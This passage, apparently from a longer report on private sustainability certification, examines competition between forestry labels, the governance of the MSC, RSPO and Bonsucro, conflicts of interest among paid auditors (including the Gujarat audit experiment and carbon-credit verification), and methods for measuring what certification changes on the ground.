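Supporters of certification often argue that FSC improved even the forests it did not certify, because rivals had to tighten their rules to look credible. Bartley agrees that competition made the industry schemes stricter and did not cause a race to the bottom. Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2003) found in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* that competition also changed FSC. To become more than a niche label in the United States, FSC had to adapt to what companies wanted, which made it harder to keep its core members satisfied.

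Judge-Lord and colleagues found that both American schemes added specific, mandatory requirements between 2008 and 2016, but FSC added more, so the gap between them widened. FSC's additions were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. The study covers only the written rules, not how strictly auditors applied them. It also cannot show that competition caused every change. For example, both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, possibly in response to something else.

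The opposite view is that rival labels let firms under pressure to get certified avoid FSC's most expensive demands. Most of the American firms that Sasser and colleagues studied did so by choosing SFI. This is compatible with the rise in SFI's standards, because SFI became stricter but remained weaker than FSC.

How much the difference between schemes matters depends on which certificates buyers accept. Lowe's gave suppliers a reason to choose FSC by naming it, whereas a buyer that asks only for "certified" wood gives them a reason to choose the cheapest certificate. Knight told TTJ that there was room for more than one scheme but that a single label was best for business. *Selling wood, not forests* (DIY International, 2002) reported that B&Q hoped FSC and PEFC would merge or reach an agreement. They did not merge, and by 2011 B&Q held chain-of-custody certificates under both. Holding both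 made certified wood easier to buy but probably weakened B&Q's power to move suppliers from PEFC to FSC.

### Who pays for certified wood?

Cashore and colleagues list two rewards that a buyer can offer a certified supplier: a price premium (more money for the same wood) and market access (continued orders). B&Q and Home Depot seem to have relied mainly on market access.

Certification cost little at the retail level. Knight put the cost at 10p for a door that sold for £50 to £75, at most 0.2 percent of the price, because raw timber makes up little of a finished door's value. B&Q said its programme had more than paid for itself. Home Depot did not charge customers extra when it switched to selling only FSC-certified framing lumber in several Californian stores, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bay Area Home Depot Stores Stock Up on Sustainable Wood* (2011).

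Shelf prices do not show what forest owners received, and growers were less content. They had paid for audits, but most of their wood was sold without the label. At the buyers' group's anniversary in 2001, the Forestry Commission's director-general, David Bills, asked members to keep their side of the bargain by preferring certified timber. He said more than 70 percent of British timber came from certified forests, but less than 10 percent still carried the label when it reached the final user.

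A forest owner in that position bears a cost to keep customers. This is reasonable for a large estate that already meets most of the standard, since it can spread the audit fee over a lot of timber. It is much worse for a small owner, or for one who would have to change how the forest is logged.

### Why most certified forest lies outside the tropics

By 2012, FSC had certified more than 160 million hectares, about 7.5 percent of the world's forest available for timber production or mixed use. PEFC had certified roughly 11 percent. The two shares overlap because some forests hold both certificates. FSC's certified area later passed 200 million hectares, then fell after FSC stopped trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus in 2022. In 2025 it was 171.4 million hectares, only slightly above its 2012 level.

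Most of the certified area is in Europe and North America, although campaigners had started with the rainforests. One reason is that northern forests were generally closer to meeting the standard. The British public forest passed its audit in 1999, and it covered four times the area of tropical moist forest that ITTO's researchers had found under sustained-yield management in its member countries a decade earlier. A well-run northern estate might need better records and some changes in practice. In Bolivia in 1991, Synnott met a logging company owner who was bitterly hostile to certification and was stripping the most accessible mahogany from his concession. Serious enforcement of any standard would have ended that business, and no plausible price premium would have made up for the loss.

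Demand for certified wood was also weak in Japan, the largest importer of tropical timber in the 1990s, where Murphy and Bendell found little pressure from campaigners or consumers. They warned that certified wood might simply go to Europe and North America while uncertified wood went to Japan and South-East Asia. British shops could then sell only certified wood without any change in how the worst loggers worked. Much tropical forest is also cleared for cattle, crops, mines and dams, and a timber buyer has no influence over a rancher who burns the trees.

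Buyer pressure works best when a few large retailers with reputations to protect buy much of a forest's output and certification adds little to the price of the final product. Producers must also be unable to sell the same wood easily to buyers who don't require certification. The retailer still has to say which certificate it will accept and set a deadline, and somebody has to check that it enforces the requirement.

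## How the palm oil, fisheries and sugarcane schemes are governed

Unilever and WWF founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) and later helped found the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), two of the schemes that came after FSC. In the mid-1990s Unilever was one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, and it used a lot of palm oil in margarine and soap. WWF also convened the early talks that led to Bonsucro, the scheme for sugarcane.

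The founders of these schemes divided power differently from FSC's founders. FSC initially gave three quarters of the votes to social and environmental groups, whereas RSPO gives three quarters to businesses and the MSC has no voting members.

### A fisheries council without members

Unilever and WWF announced their plan for the Marine Stewardship Council in 1996, four years after Canada closed its collapsed cod fishery off Newfoundland. Their consultants had seen FSC's first General Assembly nearly break down that year and advised against a voting membership.

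The MSC became a British charity whose trustees appoint their own successors, much like the design that FSC's founders had rejected in Toronto. Fishing companies, seafood buyers and conservation groups sit on one advisory council, and technical experts on another. The MSC consults both councils and the public when it revises its standard, but the trustees decide. An interest group can't take over the MSC by recruiting members, but a conservation group that dislikes a new rule can't vote against it either.

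The standard covers the health of the fish stock, the fishery's effect on the ecosystem and the quality of its management. An auditor scores the fishery on a list of indicators under each heading. To pass, it needs at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each heading. If the fishery scores below 80 on an indicator, the auditor sets a condition for improvement, normally due within the certificate's five-year life. A fishery can therefore sell fish with the label while it is still fixing a known weakness.

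Groups that took part in an assessment can object before the auditor issues the certificate. An independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, then decides whether the auditor broke the procedure or gave a score that no reasonable auditor could have given on the evidence, but does not rescore the fishery. This test is hard to meet. In a 2013 review in *Biological Conservation*, Christian and colleagues counted 19 formal objections, only one of which had stopped a certification. They argued that the standard was loose enough for auditors and adjudicators to interpret it generously.

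MSC staff replied in the same journal that objections had improved the assessments. They have a fair point that the process shouldn't be judged only by its refusals, since an objection can lead to a lower score or an extra condition. But those changes don't help an objector who thinks the fishery should have failed. WWF was in that position in 2020, when it and the Pew Charitable Trusts objected to the first certificate for a bluefin tuna fishery and lost.

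The MSC's funding adds to critics' suspicions. Companies that sell fish under its blue label pay an annual fee and a royalty, long set at 0.5 percent of the wholesale value, or £50,000 on £10 million of fish. These payments provide most of the MSC's income, so it earns more when more certified fish is sold. The MSC replies that auditors make the certification decisions and that it plays no part in them. That addresses the concern about individual certificates, but the MSC depends on royalties and its trustees set the standard that fisheries must meet.

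### Three quarters of the votes for business

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) dates from 2004 and is an association under Swiss law. GRAIN, a campaign group critical of the scheme, names Unilever, the Malaysian Palm Oil Association and WWF among RSPO's initial members. By January 2024 RSPO had more than 5,800 members, and GRAIN counts 96 percent of them as part of the industry.

However, a group's voting power depends little on how many members it has. Small buyers can join as associates for €100 a year but cannot vote, and RSPO's *The Statutes of The Roundtable On Sustainable Palm Oil* (2024) divide the voting members into seven sectors, each with a fixed share of the votes. The table combines these shares with the seats listed in RSPO's *Board of Governors* and the attendance figures in RSPO's *Summary Report and Voting Results of the 22nd General Assembly* (2025). The number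 of voters includes proxies.

| Sector | Share of votes | Board seats | Seats filled for 2025/26 | Voters in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil palm growers | 25% | 4 | 4 | 75 |
| Processors and traders | 12.5% | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| Consumer goods manufacturers | 12.5% | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Retailers | 12.5% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Banks and investors | 12.5% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Environmental NGOs | 12.5% | 2 | 2 | 14 |
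| Social NGOs | 12.5% | 2 | 2 | 12 |

A motion needs a simple majority of the weighted votes. The two NGO sectors together hold 25 percent, as do the growers, so neither group can block a motion alone even if it is united, whereas any united FSC chamber can. If the growers, processors and manufacturers all vote together, they have exactly half, and the chairperson breaks the tie.

The businesses do not always want the same thing, though. Manufacturers and retailers have brands to protect, while growers have to pay for changes on the plantation. Together, the manufacturers, retailers, banks and NGOs have 62.5 percent of the votes, so if they agree, they can impose a stricter rule on the growers and processors.

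Fixed voting shares also give great weight to each member who votes from a small sector. In November 2025, two banks shared 12.5 percent of the RSPO vote, so each counted for about as much as 19 growers. RSPO needs 80 voting members for a quorum but sets no minimum for any sector, so unlike an FSC chamber, a sector cannot stop a decision by staying away.

NGOs have more influence on the board, which decides by consensus. They held four of the 13 filled seats after the 2025 assembly. Both bank seats and one retailer seat were empty, and nobody stood for them at the next assembly either, according to RSPO's *Updates & Announcement* (2026). The vacancies probably hurt the NGOs, since banks and retailers have the least stake of any businesses in keeping plantation rules cheap to follow.

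RSPO's members also voted, with 88 percent of the weighted vote, to create an Executive Committee. The board had argued in *Resolution GA22-2b* (2025) that a single body could not both build consensus on policy and supervise the staff. The committee will have an independent chair, three other independent members and three who need not be independent. It will oversee budgets, work plans and the chief executive, while the board keeps control of strategy and has to meet only twice a year instead of four times. Independent members could make daily management less dependent on the sectors, but the board decides who qualifies for the committee.

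RSPO's money comes partly from membership fees. Most voting members pay €2,000 a year, whether they are multinationals or NGOs, although small growers pay less and the board can reduce the fee for others. RSPO also collects a charge on certified oil that companies trade, so, like the MSC, it has a financial interest in the growth of certified sales.

### The ban on clearing forest and peat

RSPO's main standard is the Principles and Criteria, which growers must meet to sell certified oil. It covers labour, land rights and the environment, and requires growers to get the free, prior and informed consent of local communities before planting on those communities' land. Working groups draft each revision, RSPO consults the public, and members vote on the result.

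The 2018 revision made the biggest change to the rules on forests. RSPO had prohibited the clearing of primary forest since 2005, but much tropical forest is secondary, meaning it has grown back after logging or farming. Growers could still clear secondary forest that lacked what assessors call high conservation value, such as rare species or resources that local people need.

From 15 November 2018, growers also had to assess how much carbon the vegetation held. This assessment separates young, regrowing forest from scrub and open land, and growers may not clear the areas classed as forest. The revision also banned new planting on peat of any depth. Growers have to drain peat before planting oil palms on it, and drained peat releases carbon dioxide and burns easily. RSPO allowed a separate procedure for communities in heavily forested countries, because the rules would otherwise have left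 them little land to develop.

Since 2013, large traders and manufacturers in RSPO had been adopting their own policies against deforestation and planting on peat, and the new RSPO standard partly caught up with those policies. Growers who wanted to sell to these companies already faced similar demands, so they gave up less by accepting the standard than its wording suggests.

The next revision of the RSPO standard passed more easily, with around 96 percent voting for it in November 2024, according to Eco-Business' *New sustainable palm oil rules win consensus amid RSPO credit price slump* (2024). Greenpeace criticised the revised standard. RSPO called Greenpeace's reporting inaccurate and said that the rules on deforestation and consent remained key criteria.

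The standard was due to take effect a year later. Shortly before then, Colombia's federation of palm growers and four other organisations proposed a six-month delay. In RSPO's *Resolution GA22-2d* (2025), they complained that RSPO had still not supplied the new certification rules, a living-wage procedure or auditor training material. The proposal passed with 58.9 percent in favour, 36.6 percent against and the rest abstaining.

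The same result would have failed at FSC, which requires two thirds of votes in favour. Excluding abstentions, 61.7 percent were in favour. RSPO's lower threshold makes it easier both to tighten a rule and to postpone one.

The growers did have a case, because a committee endorsed the new certification rules only on 14 November 2025, the day after the standard had been due to take effect, according to a notice from RSPO (2026). Audits under the new standard began on 1 June 2026, and RSPO postponed some of the pre-audit requirements again, to 1 September. Independent smallholders got no such delay, and their own revised standard applied from November 2025. InfoSAWIT (2025), an Indonesian palm oil news service, found it ironic that smallholders had to move first while large companies received extra time.

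### Who decides a complaint

The strength of RSPO's rules also depends on how it responds to reported breaches. RSPO introduced its current complaints procedures on 1 August 2017, after three public consultations (RSPO, 2017). If a complaint concerns a certified plantation or mill, RSPO refers it to the auditing company that certified the site. That company may have to carry out a special audit, for which RSPO guidance requires a new team with a different lead auditor (RSPO, 2018). Even with a new team, the company is still investigating whether it should have certified the site.

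A Complaints Panel hears the cases that RSPO decides itself, and the losing side can take the case to an Appeals Panel. Both panels consist of unpaid RSPO members, who must confirm that they have no conflict of interest. The panels can order urgent measures during an investigation, and can suspend or expel a company without the board's approval. This separation stops a company from using a board seat to protect itself, although fellow RSPO members still judge its case.

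The case of First Resources, a large palm oil company with plantations in Indonesia, tested these panels. In a 2021 complaint, NGOs alleged that First Resources controlled a network of undeclared companies, which they linked to deforestation, peat destruction, river pollution and labour abuses. RSPO's membership rules apply to a whole corporate group, so First Resources was responsible for the companies' conduct if they belonged to it, and otherwise RSPO had no authority over them.

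The Complaints Panel dismissed the allegations in 2025. Mongabay's *RSPO sparks NGO outrage for dismissing complaint over alleged shadow companies* (2025) reported that NGOs saw a loophole for companies that keep destructive operations off their books. First Resources replied that the panel had found no hidden operations or deliberate concealment.

The Appeals Panel ruled on 9 December 2025. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Why the RSPO’s Latest Appeals Decision*, it accepted that First Resources had breached transparency requirements but refused to treat four companies as part of the First Resources group. The complainants had pointed to shared owners, family shareholdings, employees who served as directors, common operating manuals and close trading ties, but the panel did not think these links proved control.

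Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights NGO, argues that the panel applied the wrong test. One clause in the membership rules treats companies with the same beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or profits from them) as one group. The panel relied instead on a narrow reading of another clause, about corporate control. If other panels follow this reading, a company could keep its certificates by moving its worst plantations into firms that its owners hold separately. Forest Peoples Programme is a critic, but it had held a seat on RSPO's board until the month before. It also noted that FSC had just adopted a procedure for deciding when companies belong to the same group.

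First Resources described the result differently. Reuters' *BRIEF-First Resources Says Roundtable Confirmed Not Breached RSPO Membership Rules, Others* (2025) carried its statement that RSPO had cleared it and that the panel had upheld a three-month suspension for "process-related considerations". MT Newswires' *RSPO Upholds Decision Clearing First Resources from Breach of Rules* (2025) reported that the company called the suspension an administrative sanction unconnected to its environmental practices. The company did not have to take any corrective action and remained a member during the suspension. Both sides therefore accept that the company was penalised over disclosure and that the panel did not hold it responsible for the four companies' land.

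Earlier suspensions had more force when customers acted on them. In 2016 RSPO suspended the certificates of IOI, a large Malaysian producer, after a complaint about its plantations in Indonesia, and Unilever, Mars and Kellogg's stopped buying from it. IOI sued RSPO, dropped the case and, after promising changes, got its certificates back within months. But a company can also leave RSPO, as the Indonesian plantation company Lonsum, part of the Indofood group, did in 2019 after a panel found labour violations on its land and ordered it to fix them. RSPO then had no power over Lonsum, and the workers had lost their route for complaints.

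RSPO has acknowledged that the system needs work. It hired a consultancy to review the procedures and explore a new grievance system, and published The Remedy Project's *Complaints and Appeals Procedures (CAP) 2017 Recommendations Report* (2025) for public comment.

### Bonsucro and the Cambodian families

Bonsucro began in the mid-2000s as the Better Sugarcane Initiative and certified its first mill in 2011. Its members include cane farmers, sugar mills, traders, food and drink companies and civil society groups. They elect a council, while a board of directors runs the organisation. Most of its funding comes from fees paid by members and certified producers. A certificate covers a mill and the farms that supply it. The mill must meet every core requirement and most of the others. Many of these requirements are based on measured quantities, such as water use or greenhouse gas emissions per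 tonne.

Families in north-western Cambodia said they had lost their homes and farmland in 2008 and 2009 to plantations linked to Mitr Phol, Thailand's largest sugar producer. NGOs complained to Bonsucro in 2011. Mitr Phol left Bonsucro while the complaint was open, and Bonsucro let it rejoin in 2015. The NGOs complained again, and Bonsucro closed the second case in 2018 without finding against the company.

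The NGOs then complained about Bonsucro itself under the responsible business guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Each participating government runs a national contact point to hear complaints about breaches of the guidelines. The British office took the case in 2019. In its final statement, in January 2022, it found that Bonsucro had not done proper human rights checks before it readmitted Mitr Phol.

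The ruling treated a standard-setter as a business with its own duties, which it could breach by admitting the wrong member. But a national contact point cannot order anyone to pay compensation, and this one reviewed Bonsucro's conduct and did not decide who owned the land. After more than ten years of complaints, the families still had no remedy from Bonsucro.

### Do industry votes weaken the rules?

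MSI Integrity, an American research group, reviewed 40 such schemes, including RSPO, in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It thought the schemes had helped companies and NGOs talk to each other, but had failed to hold companies to account or to provide remedies for people whose rights the companies had violated. It said this was partly because the people most affected, such as workers and local communities, rarely had real power in running the schemes. It concluded that private schemes should not replace public regulation.

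RSPO's board only partly fits this description. Smallholders have a seat, and an Indonesian union of forestry and plantation workers is an alternate for a Dutch NGO. Communities beside plantations have no sector and must rely on NGOs to speak for them. The Cambodian complaint fits MSI Integrity's argument better, because the families depended on NGOs at every stage and could not stop Bonsucro from readmitting the company. But the review mainly examined how schemes are designed, so it cannot show that joining one fails to improve a company's behaviour.

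The schemes reply that they need industry to take part in their governance if they are to reach a useful size. RSPO certifies roughly a fifth of the world's palm oil, and so many growers would probably not have joined a body in which they had no vote. RSPO can also point out that its forest rules became stricter in 2018 even though businesses held 75 percent of the votes. In its 2022 revision, the MSC likewise tightened its rules against cutting the fins off sharks and throwing the bodies back.

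The 2018 vote to protect forests is good evidence against the claim that an industry majority always keeps standards weak, but it is less convincing on enforcement. The companies that voted for protection could gain customers by doing so, whereas a panel that defines corporate groups broadly creates new liabilities for member companies. First Resources could keep its membership under a strict forest rule because the panel did not count the disputed land as the company's.

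Growers complain that the other member businesses vote for stricter rules but do not always buy the certified oil. Many growers recover the cost of certification by selling credits, which buyers can purchase separately from the oil, and Eco-Business reported in 2024 that credit prices had slumped. In response to the growers' complaint, RSPO sets targets for how much certified oil its other business members must buy. The board left the percentages unchanged for 2026 but extended the duty to all the downstream operations those members own, according to InfoSAWIT's *RSPO Expands Shared Responsibility Scope in 2026* (2026).

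## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

FSC, RSPO and the carbon programmes leave inspections to outside auditors, but each firm chooses and pays its own auditor. A forest manager who dislikes the result can hire a different auditor next time, and other managers may learn which auditors are strict.

In almost every audit market, firms pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. Verra, the largest issuer of voluntary carbon credits, points out in *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply to critics, that financial audits and food inspections follow the same model, and asks who else would pay.

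### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a client does not meet the standard. If the auditor reports this, the client leaves with probability *q*, and the auditor loses *V*, the profit it expected from that client's future audits. If it passes the client anyway, someone discovers the false report with probability *d*, and the auditor suffers a penalty *P*, such as the business it loses during a suspension. An auditor that cares only about money will give a false pass when

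*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

The figures below are invented. The auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the client and expects five more audits, so *V* is $50,000. The chance of losing the client is 60 percent, the chance of discovery is 2 percent, and the penalty is $500,000.

| Situation | Expected loss from reporting the failure | Expected penalty for a false pass | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
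| Starting case | $30,000 | $10,000 | False pass |
| Chance of discovery rises to 10% | $30,000 | $50,000 | Report the failure |
| Penalty rises to $2 million | $30,000 | $40,000 | Report the failure |
| Rotation rule leaves one more audit with this client | $6,000 | $10,000 | Report the failure |
| Same rotation rule, but strictness also costs $20,000 of business from other clients | $26,000 | $10,000 | False pass |
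| Someone else chooses the auditor and sets the fee | $0 | $10,000 | Report the failure |

In the starting case, a false pass stops being profitable for the auditor once the chance of discovery exceeds 6 percent or the penalty exceeds $1.5 million. Rotation is less dependable, because an auditor who has to give up one client still wants to look attractive to the next. Assigning auditors at random removes the loss, because the client no longer chooses its auditor. But a bribe above $10,000 would make the false pass profitable again, so random assignment also needs a realistic chance of discovery.

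The model assumes that auditors know when they give a false pass. Some psychologists argue instead that people who depend on a client read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing. A penalty does little to deter auditors who believe their own reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, already had many of the usual safeguards when Duflo and colleagues began their experiment there. Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

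Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

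- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

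The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59 percent were. Most of the auditors' readings for these particles fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good to be true.

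The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit but often threatened to close those at ten times the limit. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants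 in the comparison group. When the researchers cap the highest readings, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. A two-year trial also could not show whether back-checkers would eventually start colluding with auditors.

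Other audits may also be harder to check. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later and get a comparable number, and a second forester can look for stumps in a protected area. But nobody can measure whether a carbon project would have gone ahead without credit revenue, so a back-check on that question would only compare one auditor's judgment with another's.

### Which auditors find violations

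In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' compliance with codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

These are correlations, unlike the Gujarat results. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory has fixed the earlier ones. Still, the result on payment agrees with the experiment's and covers far more workplaces. The other results suggest that a scheme can also improve its audits through its choice of auditors, without changing who pays. An accreditor could require proper training and stop the same person from auditing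 a site year after year.

### Audit failures at RSPO and FSC

In November 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, and the Malaysian NGO Grassroots published a report on RSPO's auditors called *Who Watches the Watchmen?* EIA accused auditors of producing fraudulent reports that hid breaches of RSPO's rules and violations of indigenous people's rights. RSPO noted that the conclusions came from nine case studies. The report therefore showed that serious failures happened, but not how common they were.

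RSPO's members took the evidence seriously enough to vote that same week for a resolution on better oversight of auditors. According to Eco-Business' *RSPO label under fresh scrutiny*, RSPO also promised to assess all its auditors by the end of the following year. EIA and Grassroots examined the subject again in 2019 and concluded that RSPO had not done enough about the problems in the first report. Adam Harrison, a former RSPO board member, then carried out an independent review. EIA's *Sustainable palm oil watchdog’s credibility questioned by independent review* reports that his review also cast doubt on the scheme's credibility. Harrison's doubts are harder to dismiss than those of EIA, a committed critic, because he had helped govern RSPO.

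Journalists found similar problems in the timber trade. In March 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 39 media partners published *Deforestation Inc.*, an investigation of the companies that certify forest products. According to Cadwalader's *ICIJ Challenges Environmental Audits as Overlooking Deforestation* (2023), the journalists examined inspection records, environmental violations and court filings in 50 jurisdictions and found that communities or government agencies had accused many certified companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing.

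One of the FSC cases was Mil Madeiras Preciosas, a Brazilian timber company that manages more than half a million hectares of Amazon rainforest. The company boasted on its website that it had earned its certificate "with flying colors", but the authorities had fined it 36 times for environmental offences since 1998. The investigation counted 54 FSC-certified companies in Brazil with such fines. FSC requires managers to obey national law, so an auditor who renews a certificate after dozens of fines should be able to explain why. A fine doesn't prove that the auditor missed something, because the company may contest it or fix the problem before the next visit.

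In other cases, auditors saw the damage and recorded it as minor. Inside Climate News' *How Auditing Giant KPMG Became a Global Sustainability Leader* describes a Canadian logging project for which KPMG signed reports, year after year, that listed logging in protected areas and the destruction of wildlife habitat as "minor non-compliances". Members of the Blueberry River First Nations complained that KPMG's auditors never visited their community. Back-checks would not have corrected these reports, because the auditor had found the damage but understated its seriousness.

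### Carbon auditors

A carbon project's developer hires the auditor, known as a validation and verification body, and negotiates its fee. Developers want more credits to sell. Verra, the programme that oversees the auditors, collects fees that rise with the number of credits, so it also gains when auditors are generous.

Auditors have a lot of room to be generous. Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that auditors chosen and paid by developers cannot guarantee the quality of credits. Their study examined 95 Verra projects already known to have received far too many credits. Of the 33 auditors Verra had approved, 21 took part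 in the 305 audits of those projects.

Verra called this a biased sample, since the two had picked bad projects out of 2,485. It said four auditors were responsible for most of the faulty validations, and that these made up less than 4 percent of all the projects its auditors had validated. It also blamed other causes, including alleged fraud by the former chief executive of C-Quest Capital, a developer of cookstove projects.

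*Caveat emptor*, published by REDD-Monitor, reprinted a reply in which Coglianese and Giles said they had never claimed the sample was representative. They said they wanted to know whether a few bad auditors had approved the worst projects, and the answer was no. Both counts can be correct, since four auditors could have approved most of the bad projects while 17 others approved at least one. But the study cannot show that payment by developers caused the failures, because developers paid every auditor in it. A faulty crediting method can also lead an honest auditor to approve too many credits. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence on the effect of payment because it compared the same auditors under two systems.

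Verra says in its defence that its staff review every audit before issuing credits, frequently find problems, and then refuse credits or reduce their number. This is a useful second check, but it also means that auditors often approve claims that Verra's staff find fault with. The defence does not include the rate at which auditors reject projects, and even that rate would be hard to interpret, because developers can withdraw or fix a weak project before the auditor finishes.

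The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents the auditors, replied that its members check whether a project follows the programme's methods and rules, while the programme is responsible for the credits it issues. This description of the job is reasonable, but much narrower than Verra's assurance to buyers that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real".

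### Do reputation and accreditation keep auditors honest?

Auditors and the schemes that use them argue that an auditor caught giving false passes would lose its accreditation and reputation, and that this penalty outweighs any one client's fees. A company such as SGS, which sells inspections in many industries, could lose business in all of them because of one scandal.

Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but false reporting was still common there. A reputation for leniency can also attract clients, because a plant that expects to fail will look for a lenient auditor. Buyers of certified goods could reward strict auditors, but a shopper who sees the FSC label seldom learns which company inspected the forest.

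Accreditors and crediting programmes sometimes punish auditors. The UN board in charge of the Clean Development Mechanism suspended two of its largest auditors, DNV in 2008 and SGS in 2009, and reinstated both within months. Verra suspended four auditors involved in 37 rice-growing projects. In 2024 it also started scoring auditors on accuracy, consistency and adherence to its standards, and those with poor scores must improve or risk suspension. Verra presents the rice suspensions as proof that its oversight works. They show that it will penalise auditors, but penalties deter false passes only if auditors expect to be caught. Regular back-checks would create that expectation more effectively than an occasional suspension after a scandal.

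### Other remedies

Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same plant did not prevent false reports. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a separate body that can investigate and fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but the Act did not include it. With rotation, each new auditor must spend time learning a complicated client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may suit such cases.

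Courts could raise the penalty by making auditors compensate people harmed by careless audits. Survivors of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh sued Bureau Veritas, which had inspected a garment supplier in the building for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. They lost in the Ontario courts in 2017 and again on appeal in 2018. The inspections had not covered the building's structure. An auditor can therefore limit its liability by agreeing to check less, unless the standard-setter fixes what every audit must cover.

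Publishing audit reports makes bad audits more likely to be discovered, at little cost, because NGOs and journalists can compare the reports with court records and conditions on the ground. But somebody needs the time and money to make these checks, which usually come after the product has reached the shops. A defender of the carbon market quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* points out that buyers can also consult ratings agencies, which grade projects by risk instead of giving a yes or no. Ratings are useful if the agency doesn't depend on the project's developer for its income. Duflo and colleagues note that in bond markets, the ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed most from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

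Pooled fees and random assignment have the best evidence behind them. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment of auditors, and 3ie (2019) adds that the auditors were to receive a predetermined fee.

India's national government partly followed this example in its Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025. The rules set up a register of certified auditors and provide for random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*), but the government left the fees and the method of assignment to later guidelines (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, 2025). If plants still negotiate the price and pay the auditor themselves, random assignment will remove only part of the conflict of interest. On 30 December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change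 announced which bidders were eligible to run the agency in charge of the new system.

A private standard-setter could introduce pooled fees and random assignment without waiting for a law, since it already decides whose audits it will accept. Setting different fees for different types and sizes of project would answer much of Verra's objection that carbon projects vary too much for a standard fee. Competition between schemes is a bigger obstacle. A polluting plant in Gujarat could not choose another regulator, but a forest owner who expects to fail under an auditor assigned by FSC can apply to PEFC instead.

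## What certification has changed on the ground

Even an honest audit shows only that a forest meets the standard. The forest may have met it before its manager applied, in which case certification changed nothing in the forest.

Managers of well-run forests have good reason to apply for certification first, since their forests can pass without expensive changes. In Mexico, early promoters of FSC looked for forests that were already well managed, according to Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* Certified forests there were about six times as large as uncertified ones on average, and they tended to lie farther from cities, where there is usually less pressure to clear land. In a simple comparison of the two groups, these existing advantages would look like effects of FSC, a problem known as selection bias.

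Selection matters a great deal to campaigners and governments that support certification to change how companies log, farm or fish. It matters less to a shopper who only wants wood from a well-managed forest, because a label that picks out the best forests is still accurate.

### How researchers separate the effect from the selection

Researchers were able to assign auditors at random in Gujarat, but forest managers decide whether to seek a certificate. Impact studies therefore rely on two main methods, often together. One is matching, which compares each certified site with uncertified sites that are similar in features such as size, slope and distance from a road. Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as the manager's skill.

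The other method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over time. The invented figures below show the share of forest lost each year.

| Group | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified forests | 1.0% | 0.6% | −0.4 points |
| Similar uncertified forests | 1.4% | 1.2% | −0.2 points |

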